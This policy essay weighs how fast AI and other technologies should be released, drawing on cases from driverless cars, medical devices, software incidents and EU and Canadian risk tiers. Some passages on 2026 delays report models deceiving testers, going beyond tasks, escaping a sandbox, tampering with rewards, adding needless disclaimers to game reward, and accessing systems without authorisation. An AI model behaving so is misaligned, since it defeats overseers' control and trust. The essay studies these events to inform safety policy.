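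Trials of this kind already exist outside AI. In 2015, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try financial products on a limited number of customers under supervision. More than 50 regulators have since adopted the approach. It suits finance fairly well because a regulator can limit the number of customers and often require compensation if a product fails.

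Guerreiro and colleagues treat irreversible release as a special case in which the second period has no weight. A trial then has no value, so the regulator should allow products whose expected benefits exceed expected harms. This model is too simple for schools, where some could try a tool while others stay out. It better describes publishing a model's weights, since a developer can't publish them to 1% of the world and take them back later.

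### Releasing driverless cars before they are nearly perfect

Using a technology can also make it safer. In Gans's main example, people can only keep using a harmful system or abandon it, but developers of driverless cars can use what happens on the road to improve the software. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves simulated this effect in *The Enemy of Good* (2017), comparing early release with waiting until the cars are nearly perfect.

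*Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of RAND's scenarios. In one, Americans can buy driverless cars in 2020, when the cars are 10% safer than the average human driver. Experience makes the cars about 90% safer by 2035, and by 2060 they account for 80% of all miles driven. In the other, regulators keep the cars off the market until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. People then adopt them faster, but the cars don't reach 80% of miles until 2070. Early release saves 1.1 million lives by 2070, compared with 580,000 if regulators wait.

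Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios with different assumptions about adoption, improvement and human driving. Over the long term, releasing autonomous vehicles early saved more lives in all of them. In the short term it did so in "nearly all conditions", according to a passage from the report quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*.

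The simulation assumes that more driving produces faster improvement. In the early-release scenario, the cars are nearly perfect by 2035, five years before cars go on sale in the delayed scenario. The assumption is plausible if companies collect records of unusual situations and use them to update the whole fleet. It would be less plausible if a few thousand test cars could find most of the same situations, or if companies failed to learn from them.

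The other important assumption is that the cars are safer than human drivers from the first day. If that is true and they only get better, early release can hardly increase deaths in the long run. But the first cars could be more dangerous. About 37,000 people died on the roads in 2016. At that rate, cars that were 10% more dangerous than human drivers and drove a tenth of all miles would cause roughly 370 extra deaths a year until they improved.

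Nobody could have ruled this out by test driving alone, as Kalra's earlier work with Paddock showed. Kalra and Groves acknowledge this and say there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety. Kalra also warns that a crash could cause a public backlash that stops the industry, and concludes that the right time for release is probably somewhere between "just better than average" and nearly perfect. RAND discloses that Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a driverless vehicle company, and says neither the spouse nor the company influenced the work.

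Since then, Waymo's limited service in some American cities has already produced strong evidence about serious crashes. A company can therefore gain real experience with a limited fleet and expand when the evidence is stronger, instead of either waiting or selling millions of people cars that are barely safer than human drivers.

### Matching the advice to the deployment

Before applying any of these models, a regulator should ask how people would discover any harm and whether they could then stop using the system. The answers for some real uses of AI are roughly as follows.

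| Deployment | How people discover harm | Can people stop? | Reasonable approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine chatbot update | Tests find some faults; users find others | Usually within days | Release to a small share, then widen |
| Program that finds fractures on X-rays | Tests on past scans find many faults | Yes, if radiologists stay in practice | Test first, then monitor use |
| Driverless taxis | Simulation and driving both help | Yes, but deaths are permanent | Begin with a limited fleet once there is good evidence of safety |
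| Chatbots in schools | Mostly through years of use | Often with difficulty | Begin in some schools and compare them with others |
| Hiring software | Someone must check rejected applicants | Usually, but lost jobs may be irreversible | Require checks before relying on a trial |
| Publishing a frontier model's weights | Tests and restricted trials help | No, once others have copies | Wait for strong evidence before release |
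| Using a frontier model to build its successor | Tests and limited internal trials help | Perhaps not if control fails | Delay this use while outsiders examine the model |

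## What slower cycles cost

A company loses money when a delay keeps it from selling a finished product. It also learns later about faults that only appear in use. We have to weigh these losses against any safety improvements made in the extra time. The best measurements come from medical devices, because the FDA has relaxed its rules for some types of device but not others.

### Moving medical devices to a lower tier

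The FDA puts each type of device in one of three risk classes. Class III devices, the riskiest, generally need premarket approval with clinical evidence. Class II devices usually go through the quicker 510(k) route, and most makers of Class I devices only have to register. As evidence about a type of device builds up, the FDA sometimes moves it down a class.

In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025) uses these moves as a natural experiment, comparing each type of device that moved with similar types that did not, before and after the move. The two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, and companies found the timing of the moves hard to predict (soft contact lenses, for example, waited nearly a decade). Both facts make it more likely that the lighter rules caused the later differences.

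| Outcome | High to moderate risk (Class III to II) | Moderate to low risk (Class II to I) |
|---|---|---|
| Patent filings | Up by at least 140% | Up 62%, but not statistically significant in the preferred comparison |
| New companies | Up 600%, counting applications to the FDA | Up 72%, counting patents |
| Price of procedures using the device | No clear change | Down 32% |
| Serious injuries and deaths | No clear change, but a possible rise in hospitalisations | Hospitalisations down 61–71%; deaths probably down too |

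Some of these percentages look dramatic because the starting numbers were tiny. A 600% rise in new companies means going from about one a decade to seven. In *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, the economist Matthew Fiedler reports that an average type of higher-risk device gained about 15 patents a year on top of 8, and 2.3 new devices a year on top of 0.5. That is still a large effect, and it suggests that the strictest tier had been keeping several useful products a year off the market for each type of device.

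Small and inexperienced companies gained most from the move. Among the higher-risk devices, companies with the least experience of FDA delays submitted about 850% more new devices afterward, compared with 50% more for the most experienced. Rogers cites a survey of 204 mostly young companies that put the average cost of premarket approval at $75 million and of 510(k) clearance at $24 million. A large manufacturer can pay the difference, but the higher cost may keep a start-up from developing a device at all.

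The safety results are harder to interpret, because it seems odd that hospitalisations fell after the FDA stopped reviewing a product. Rogers's main explanation is that companies had more to fear from lawsuits. In the 1990s, a company with a Class II device could often defend itself in court by pointing to its FDA clearance, but lost that defence when the device moved to Class I. Safety improved more at large companies, which can't escape damages as easily by going bankrupt. When the FDA relaxed the rules for another group of devices in 2015, their makers had already lost the defence, and safety didn't change.

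This is some of the best evidence for Gabriel Weil's view that liability can replace rules imposed before release. But it comes from fairly simple devices with well-understood dangers, such as ventilator tubing. The result for the higher-risk devices is less reassuring. The FDA started only 12 of the moves from Class III to Class II that Rogers studied, and the study's preferred comparison suggests that hospitalisations rose afterwards. The study covers too few types of device to rule out a modest increase in harm.

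Rogers also estimates that moving a device from Class III to Class II worsens its safety record only if the device is less than about 30 years old. For moves from Class II to Class I, the threshold is 63 years. Both figures are rough because they come from fitting a straight line to scattered results. Still, more than 80% of today's Class III device types are over 30 years old, which suggests that the FDA keeps many devices in the top tier for too long. The large language models behind today's chatbots are much younger and change every few months, so this finding gives little support for relaxing the rules on them.

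The study also can't separate the cost of waiting from the cost of collecting evidence, since a device that moves down a class has less of both. And it measures only the cost of getting a new device to market. An AI device with a pre-authorised change plan could face that same cost and then update much more cheaply.

### The cost of going first

Some of the delay in medical regulation comes from uncertainty about what the regulator wants. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, compared the first company to seek approval for a new type of high-risk device with the companies that followed. The pioneers spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in approval, about 28 months compared with 21 for followers. OrthoStreams' *What's the Real Reason for FDA Device Delays?* (2015) reports that the sample covered 847 approvals in 249 categories between 1977 and 2007.

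Stern estimated that the extra delay costs more than 7% of the total spent on bringing such a device to market. That would be more than $5 million on a $75 million project, so a company might reasonably decide to let a rival go first.

Stern found that approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was, even though a pioneer's less familiar technology might be expected to need more study. Approval times fell when the FDA published clear guidelines on what it wanted to see. A regulator can therefore shorten the delays in a strict tier, without accepting weaker evidence, by publishing its tests early. For frontier AI, this favours testing against published criteria over stopping releases on unpublished ones. It also slightly favours a fixed waiting period, because a company can at least plan for one.

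### What the software surveys show

Most software has no regulator, so teams choose their own release cycles. DORA, a research programme at Google, has asked thousands of software workers how often their teams release changes and how often a change fails, meaning someone has to repair it or roll it back immediately.

In DORA's 2024 report, the best-performing teams released whenever they needed to, often several times a day, and said that about 5% of their changes failed. The worst released between once a month and once every six months, and about 40% of their changes failed. The groups in between don't fit this pattern, though people often cite figures like these to show that faster release is also safer. Teams that released between once a day and once a week reported that 20% of their changes failed, compared with 10% for teams that released between once a week and once a month.

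The failure rate also doesn't reflect how many changes a team makes. A team that releases three times a day and fails 5% of the time has about 55 failures a year, while one that releases four times a year and fails 40% of the time has one or two. Small failures are usually easier to repair, so the fast team may still be better off. But for a medical tool, 55 faulty versions a year could be worse than two, depending on how many patients each one reaches and how quickly someone notices the fault.

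In DORA's 2019 report, teams that needed approval from an outside manager or committee were 2.6 times as likely to be among the low performers, and DORA found no evidence that such approval was associated with fewer failures. This is a reason to doubt that adding a committee will catch faults. A committee that reviews 40 changes in a weekly meeting probably can't examine any of them closely.

But these surveys can't show that fast release or light approval causes good results. A team with excellent automatic tests can release often and has few failures, but it might have just as few if it released less often. A company may also add an approval committee because its software keeps breaking, in which case the failures caused the approvals. The same person usually reports both the team's habits and its results, and may view both too favorably. And people can only report failures they noticed,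 so the surveys miss hidden harms.

DORA's recent work on AI complicates the case for speed. In 2024, a 25% increase in AI use was associated with a 1.5% fall in how quickly teams delivered software and a 7.2% fall in its stability. DORA suspected that AI made it easy to write large changes, which are riskier. The 2025 report surveyed nearly 5,000 people, about 90% of whom used AI at work. Teams that used it more now delivered faster, but their software was still less stable.

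DORA found in 2025 that unstable software was still associated with worse products and more burnout, even though faster teams might also be able to repair their faults faster. The cause is again uncertain, since struggling teams may turn to AI for help. At the least, these findings suggest that testing hasn't kept up with the amount of code people write with AI.

### What the 2026 delays cost

Frontier developers have recently begun to delay their work, which gives some idea of the costs at the top capability tier. Anthropic has postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei said the company wanted time to improve its alignment work and the security of the model's weights, and that no incident had prompted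 the delay.

Nobody outside the company can yet quantify the effect of slower cycles. Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company three months ahead of its nearest rival would lose about half its lead in six weeks if the rival didn't slow down. Against a Chinese rival 6 to 12 months behind, it would lose between 12% and 23% of its lead. The loss would be smaller if the rival also slowed down. During the delay, the company could still use its chips to serve customers or test its existing models.

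The delay also leaves less staff time for building more capable models. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from this work to projects such as alignment. Customers lose nothing immediately, because they can still use the current models.

Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests. It also restricted its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company held back Mythos for four months earlier in the year. These delays cost Anthropic sales of models it has already paid to train.

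The two kinds of delay also prevent different kinds of learning. When a company holds back a finished model, it can't see how the public would use or attack that model, though it can still try better classifiers on models already in use. If it pauses training instead, nobody can study the next model because it doesn't exist yet. The second loss bothers Amodei less because he wants more time to study existing models.

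OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra shows how little users can lose from a cancelled release when a company releases models often. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that in tests the model tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). But the company had launched GPT-6 Astra in September and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so users waited at most two months longer than planned for a newer model.

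OpenAI presumably lost more than its users did, since it had paid to train a model it couldn't sell, but it may have kept much of what it learned. If GPT-6.2 Astra passes tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, OpenAI learned from those failures without exposing the public to them.

### What the time bought

Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues*, 2026). That total is hard to judge without knowing how serious the issues were. It could include thousands of outdated settings and only a handful of ways to steal a model's weights. Some of the fixes may also have come before the delay, or might have happened without it.

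Anthropic trains its models partly on simulated tasks, called environments. By spring 2026, it was producing them faster than it could check them, and some let a model earn rewards by cheating. In April, the company stopped all changes to its environments for about a month, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Staff rebuilt the underlying software and found problems in more than 10% of the environments, which they repaired before using them again.

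To test how much damage such environments could do, the company later trained a model on 80 flawed ones. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other computer systems and tampered with its own rewards. Several of Anthropic's public models behaved much better, as did the same model before this training. So the month of repairs probably removed a real danger, although the experiment concentrated flawed environments far more than ordinary training would.

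The freeze still left many problems uncaught. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use. In July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests in another organisation's environment. The company had spent months improving its security by then, but extra time helps only with the problems people think to work on, and the company had paid too little attention to outside tests.

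The spring security work also used a lot of engineering time and kept new features from customers. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped developing most new features. If each engineer spent two months on this, the work took 25 years of engineering time.

Some delays are much smaller. In February, staff noticed that a version of Mythos still in training had started writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and adding excessive disclaimers, apparently to earn more reward. They rolled back three days of training, corrected the environments and carried on. With an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company didn't detect a tendency to cheat until late in training, when undoing it would have meant losing far more training. Good monitoring during training can therefore save more time than it takes.

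OpenAI has built something similar for its agents since its own pause in August. According to Fortune (2026), its new tools are meant to alert safety staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour, and they stop the model automatically if nobody resolves the alert in that time. A false alarm then delays work by perhaps an hour or two, which is trivial compared with six weeks.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues that companies should take "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards rather than wait a fixed period (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Anthropic partly works this way. Its engineers had to meet set criteria before they returned to their old jobs in the spring, and Amodei says the company may put off pretraining again if its safety work isn't good enough by January. This approach wastes less time than a fixed wait when the work goes quickly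 and allows more time when it goes badly. But a company that sets its own standard can also lower it when a rival is about to overtake it, whereas a fixed minimum, though cruder, is harder to justify abandoning.

### An update sent to everyone at once

Delay does a different kind of harm when the update is meant to protect people. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows to detect attacks, and it frequently sends out small data files describing new ones. On 19 July 2024, it sent a faulty file to all its customers at once, and about 8.5 million computers crashed, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. The insurance analysts Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the largest American companies at $5.4 billion.

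CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then, most of the affected computers couldn't start up properly to receive the correction, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. According to the company's own analysis, the file made the software look for 21 pieces of information when it had only 20. Earlier files had never used the last one, so the fault had gone unnoticed for months.

CrowdStrike already let customers delay new versions of the main program, but it treated the data files as too small and too urgent for such delays. A rule based on the kind of change might well have exempted them too. A staged rollout would have worked much better, since the faulty file crashed computers immediately. If the company had sent it to 1% of the computers and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The other customers would have waited one more hour for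 protection against some new attacks. CrowdStrike now releases these files in stages.

### When users wait for a repair

In October 2026, waiting to fix two critical flaws in PHP was more dangerous than moving quickly. PHP is a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, and its makers released emergency patches on 21 October, The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches*. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models. News of the flaws had leaked early, and people feared that attackers would use AI to exploit them before websites could install the patches. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

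SC Media UK reported that attackers had broken into a researcher's vulnerable decoy servers within five days, but nobody had reported mass attacks. Websites that waited a day or two may therefore have avoided harm, but they couldn't have known that beforehand, and a two-week wait would have been reckless. Sites that limited access also gained time before they had to rely on a new fix.

Whether to test a repair before installing it depends on whether attackers know about the flaw. Suppose a break-in would cost a website $1 million, and there is a 2% chance that the repair itself is faulty and does $100,000 of damage. Installing it untested has an expected cost of $2,000. If attackers know about the flaw and have a 1% chance of breaking in each day, a day of testing costs $10,000 on average, so the site should install the repair immediately. If hardly anyone knows and the daily chance is 1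 in 10,000, a day of testing costs only $100 on average, so the site should test first.

AI is making the first situation more common because it finds flaws faster than people repair them. EconoTimes reports that by late November, Anthropic had found 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and confirmed repairs for 629, about 12%. A researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maintainers privately and gives them time to repair it before publishing the details. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts that time from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. A shorter deadline should make maintainers hurry, but if they miss it, attackers get the details while users are still exposed.

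A law that delayed every update by 14 days would have left websites exposed to a widely known flaw during that time, but one that exempted all security updates would not have stopped CrowdStrike's file. A better law would require an urgent update to run on a small share of machines for an hour before everyone gets it. CrowdStrike could have done this because it controlled the rollout. PHP's developers could only publish their fix and hope that millions of website owners installed it, so for software like PHP, the law would have to place this duty on the large hosting companies that install updates for many sites.

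## Can tiers based on use be applied consistently?

A law that slows the release of hiring software but not of ordinary chatbots needs a way to tell them apart. If two assessors would put the same product in different tiers, how quickly it can be released depends on who assesses it. The European Union sorts systems mainly by the purpose their makers declare, while Canada's government scores each of its own projects with a questionnaire. General-purpose assistants are hard to classify under either method.

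### How the AI Act sorts systems

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels of risk, and a system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. The dates below come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, which the Parliament updated in October 2026.

| Tier | What puts a system there | Example | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | One of nine banned practices | Social scoring | February 2025 for eight, December 2026 for the ninth |
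| High-risk, by use | A use listed in Annex III | Ranking job applicants | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk, by product | Being a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment | AI in robot-assisted surgery | 2 August 2028 |
| Transparency duties | Talking to people or generating content, among other things | A customer-service chatbot | Mostly 2 August 2026 |
| Everything else | None of the above | A program that sorts photos of machine parts | No duties specific to this tier |

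The tiers can overlap. A chatbot that interviews job applicants is high-risk, and its maker must also make sure applicants know they are talking to a machine.

Annex III covers eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement, but only certain uses within each. Under employment, for example, it lists ranking applicants but not tracking an employer's reputation online. The Commission can add uses that meet the criteria in Article 7. Until it does, an assessor can't move a system into this tier just because it seems dangerous.

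### The exemption for minor tasks

A system with a use listed in Annex III can still escape the high-risk tier under Article 6(3) if its intended task is one of these:

- a narrow procedural task, such as finding duplicate documents
- improving the result of work that a person has already finished
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing those decisions unless a person properly reviews them
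- preparing for an assessment, for example by indexing files.

A system that profiles people can never qualify for the exemption. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone's characteristics, such as reliability or performance at work.

The exemption partly answers the complaint in "AI as Normal Technology" that hiring is too broad a category, since a program that only turns scanned CVs into text would probably qualify. But the provider decides whether its own system qualifies. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that the provider must record its reasons and register the system. A system that meets one of the conditions and doesn't profile people is exempt even if some risk remains. But a provider can't avoid the high-risk tier just by having a person approve each recommendation.

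The draft gives many examples from hiring, and some of them are very close to each other.

| Not high-risk | High-risk |
|---|---|
| Writes a job description from qualifications a recruiter chose | Chooses the qualifications itself |
| Organises the CVs received for a job so that recruiters can search them | Searches CV databases and produces a shortlist |
| Checks a lawyer's bar membership against the official register | Combines an applicant's records into a risk score |
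| Recommends vacancies to a jobseeker who runs the tool | Recommends vacancies to jobseekers on behalf of an employment agency |

The vacancy tools could run identical software. The draft separates them by who controls the tool, which is sensible because an agency's choices can keep a jobseeker from seeing a job. But this means an assessor can't classify a product by examining the software alone.

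The two CV tools are harder to separate because a searchable database has to show its results in some order. A database that shows the newest CVs first is filing them, but a developer could change it in an afternoon to show the best matches first, which is close to ranking.

### Later dates and unfinished guidance

The rules for Annex III uses were due to apply from August 2026, and those for regulated products from August 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the first by 16 months and the second by 12, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, according to the European Parliament.

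Guidance on classification is late too. Duball (2026) reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* that the Commission missed a February 2026 deadline for its guidelines and published a draft on 19 May. It took comments until 23 July and has said it will adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*. The guidelines won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

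In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), law professor Raposo calls the July changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks they mainly gave the EU more time. Some of the substance is still undecided, because the Commission must also specify which duties it may limit for AI in regulated products, and under what conditions (Future of Privacy Forum, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026).

The transition rules give companies a reason to update less. Most high-risk systems that were on the market before a cut-off date fall under the Act only if their design later changes significantly. A company with an old hiring tool may therefore put off a major redesign, even one that would make the tool fairer.

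### How often classifiers are unsure

In March 2023, the German organisation appliedAI tried to classify 106 AI systems used in companies. Its *AI Act* (2023) reports that 18% were high-risk, 42% low-risk and 40% unclear. The true share of high-risk systems could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%, so a regulator couldn't tell from these results how many similar products a law requiring slower updates for high-risk systems would affect.

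That figure is now out of date, because appliedAI worked from drafts of the Act and didn't consider the Article 6(3) exemption. The appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* adds that the systems came mostly from industry and that descriptions with too little detail caused some of the doubt. The final Act and the draft guidelines have probably settled some of the unclear cases. But the white paper grouped them under critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement, where a wrong classification could do serious harm.

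In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) had 78 employees of a large industrial company each use an online questionnaire to classify an AI system under the final Act. The researchers watched 11 of them, and only half of those who later answered a question about confidence felt confident applying the rules with the tool. The other 67 worked alone, and 21 of them reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine of the 21 mentioned the question about regulated products, which involves knowing when any of 20 other EU laws requires an outside assessment.

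People struggled most with systems that had many functions or were still changing. They also had trouble with basic terms such as "safety component", which the AI Act and the EU's machinery law define differently. Several people misread the question about banned practices and considered how someone might misuse their system rather than how it was meant to be used.

Neither study measures how often assessors disagree. appliedAI gave each system a single verdict, and Schnitzer and colleagues studied what people found difficult. A direct test would have several assessors classify the same system descriptions and measure how much they agree beyond chance. Suppose two assessors each call 20% of systems high-risk. If they chose at random, they would agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). If they agree on 84%, they are only halfway between chance and perfect agreement (a kappa of 0.5). Classifications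 this inconsistent would be a poor basis for deciding which products must wait.

Language models could make such tests cheaper. appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* classified the riskiest product of each of 628 German AI start-ups, using legal expertise, a language model and manual checks. A model can apply the same reading of the law to thousands of products, but if that reading is wrong, it will repeat the mistake across all of them. Agreement between two copies of a model would therefore be little evidence that their classifications are correct.

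### Canada's questionnaire

Canadian federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for the automated decision systems they use. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page, last updated in May 2026, explains the scoring. The 65 questions about risk are worth up to 169 points, and the 41 questions about precautions are worth up to 77. If a department earns at least 80% of the precaution points, it deducts 15% from its risk score. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the system's impact level.

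| Level | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | 0–25% |
| II | Moderate | 26–50% |
| III | High | 51–75% |
| IV | Very high | 76–100% |

Higher levels carry stricter duties, such as more peer review and more human involvement in decisions. For example, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps staff manage a claims workload show 30 risk points under an older version of the form. That score put the system at Level I, which required no peer review.

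Anyone who enters the same answers gets the same level, which is an advantage over the AI Act. But assessors can disagree about the answers. Each level is about 42 points wide, so if two assessors differ by 10 points, they have roughly a one-in-four chance of assigning different levels.

Adding up points can also produce odd results. Questions about data can earn 55 points, slightly more than the 52 for all the questions about impact on people. A system that scored the maximum for impact and type of decision, but zero elsewhere, would get 60 out of 169, or 36%, which is only Level II. Any real system would score some points elsewhere, but the example shows how easily harmless features can offset a serious danger in the total score.

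Canada has also revised the form's questions and scoring since 2019, according to the World Privacy Forum (2024). A system could therefore change level at its next review even if neither the software nor its use has changed.

### One assistant under both schemes

Suppose a recruiter uploads 200 CVs for one job to a general-purpose assistant and asks for the ten best applicants. Annex III clearly covers ranking applicants. The exemption doesn't apply, because the assistant is evaluating people from their personal data. This holds even if the recruiter reads all ten CVs and makes the final choice.

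But under the AI Act, the tier depends on what the assistant's maker intended, as shown in its instructions, advertisements and technical documents. The draft guidelines would probably lead to these results:

| How the maker presents the assistant | High-risk? | Who has the provider's duties? |
|---|---|---|
| Advertises it for screening applicants | Yes | The maker |
| Presents it as suitable for almost any work, without excluding hiring | Yes | The maker |
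| Excludes hiring in its terms of service but promotes it in advertisements | Yes | The maker |
| Clearly excludes hiring everywhere | Not as sold | Possibly the recruiter's employer |

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) thinks the draft effectively presumes that broadly marketed assistants are high-risk, which "may set a high bar" for makers who want to show otherwise. Many makers advertise their products for recruitment or legal research, so a line in the terms of service may not be enough to overcome that presumption.

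The Act is less clear if the maker has excluded hiring everywhere. A company that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on this rule and will need to settle whether typing a request counts as changing the purpose. If it does, a firm with two recruiters could become responsible for documenting a model it can't inspect. Otherwise, nobody has the high-risk duties, even though the assistant is ranking applicants.

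When the maker is responsible, the whole assistant is high-risk, including the parts unrelated to hiring. An unplanned update could count as a substantial modification because of its effect on hiring, and the maker would have to withhold it from every user until it had reassessed the assistant. The maker could avoid this by selling a separate hiring version on a slower release cycle and having the general version refuse to rank applicants. Some recruiters would get round the refusal by asking which of ten "profiles" best fits a description, but it would still make the exclusion of hiring much more credible than a line in the terms of service would.

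Canada's scheme avoids the question of intended purpose because the department assesses its own project. A private recruiter has no duty to use the form, though the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* page lets anyone do so. Suppose a federal department wants to rank applicants with the same assistant, and its answers earn these points:

| Area | Points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
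| Project | 8 | 22 |
| System | 8 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 11 | 15 |
| Type of decision | 4 | 8 |
| Impact | 28 | 52 |
| Data | 29 | 55 |
| Total | 88 | 169 |

The score is 52%, which is Level III. If the department also earns 62 of the 77 points for precautions, the score drops by 15%, to 44%, which is Level II. With 61 points, the score stays at 52% and Level III.

A department can also end up at a lower level, with lighter duties, because it knows less about its supplier's model. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. If the assistant's maker won't explain how it works or what data it uses, the department might lose ten points and drop to 46%, again Level II. Giving unknown answers the highest score would be safer and would give suppliers a reason to share the information.

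### When users change the tier

A system can move into another tier because people start using it differently. Suppose recruiters begin by reading all 200 CVs that a database search returns. After a year they trust the search and open only the first 20. The software hasn't changed, but the order of the results now determines who gets considered. The European Commission takes this kind of reliance into account in its example of a background-check tool, which it says heavily influences who advances even though a person formally reviews the results.

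Fast feedback can speed up this drift. If the developer retrains the search every night on which CVs recruiters open, the tool will learn to put the CVs they tend to choose at the top. A filing system could then become a ranking system within weeks without anyone deciding to build one. An assessor who relied on the original description would still call it exempt.

The AI Act handles changes in a system's use badly when nobody announces them. The provider classifies a system by its intended purpose before selling it. If the provider learns that customers are using the system to rank applicants and starts advertising this use, the purpose has clearly changed. If the provider says nothing, it can argue that customers are misusing the product. That gives it a reason not to look closely at how they use it.

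Canada requires departments to review their assessments on a schedule and whenever a system's functions or scope change. The scheduled reviews matter most for drift, because they don't depend on anyone noticing a change first. The Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews for Levels III and IV, which is reasonable for known dangers. But a system that started at Level I may then drift longest before anyone checks it.

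The maker of a general assistant could look for drift by sampling sessions. By the rule of three, if 1 in 1,000 sessions involves ranking applicants, a random sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one. An automatic classifier could count these sessions so that staff needn't read private conversations. A regulator should set its threshold by the number of people affected rather than the share of sessions. On a service with 10 million sessions a day, 1 in 1,000 is 10,000 sessions. If each involves 50 applicants, the assistant ranks half a million people a day, probably far more than most specialised hiring tools.

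## Can tiers based on capability be measured?

Sorting models by what they can do avoids the question of how people use a general-purpose assistant, but it requires measuring the models' abilities. The four main candidate measures are the computing used to train a model, how well it predicts text, its combined score on many benchmarks, and its results on tests for particular dangerous abilities. Developers normally want high scores to attract customers, but if the law made them wait 60 days when a model exceeded a threshold on any of these measures, they would prefer the model to look weaker than it is.

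### Training compute

The EU, California and New York already classify AI models by training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must then test it for serious dangers and report serious incidents. California and New York set their threshold for a frontier model ten times higher, at 10²⁶.

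A developer can estimate the number of operations needed to train a model before training begins. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so a model with 200 billion weights and 20 trillion tokens of training text needs about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the European threshold and about a quarter of the American one. A regulator could therefore assign a provisional tier, and require the developer to protect the weights from theft, before the model exists.

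But developers keep getting more ability from the same amount of computing. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took under 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Anthropic's Sam McCandlish later clarified that this includes reinforcement learning. One commenter on that post noted that "most" leaves room for the company's largest models to exceed the threshold.

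California requires a developer to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. A Claude model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations wouldn't trigger that duty, however capable it was. The threshold will also get weaker every year unless lawmakers lower it. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 10²⁵ in two years. backslashN worries about international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, since a dangerous model might soon need only a small one.

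Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, anticipated another problem. Companies were starting to improve their models by having them reason for longer when answering. A model that spends an hour on a problem instead of a minute uses 60 times as much computing, but none of that computing counts as training.

A developer could also stay under the threshold by training a small model on a large one's answers. The small model might gain much of the large one's capability with a fraction of the compute, so a rule has to specify whether the compute used to train the large model counts toward the small model's total. Compute is still a useful first filter because it lets regulators exclude thousands of small models that don't need weeks of testing, but it is a poor way to rank models near the frontier.

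### What pretraining loss measures

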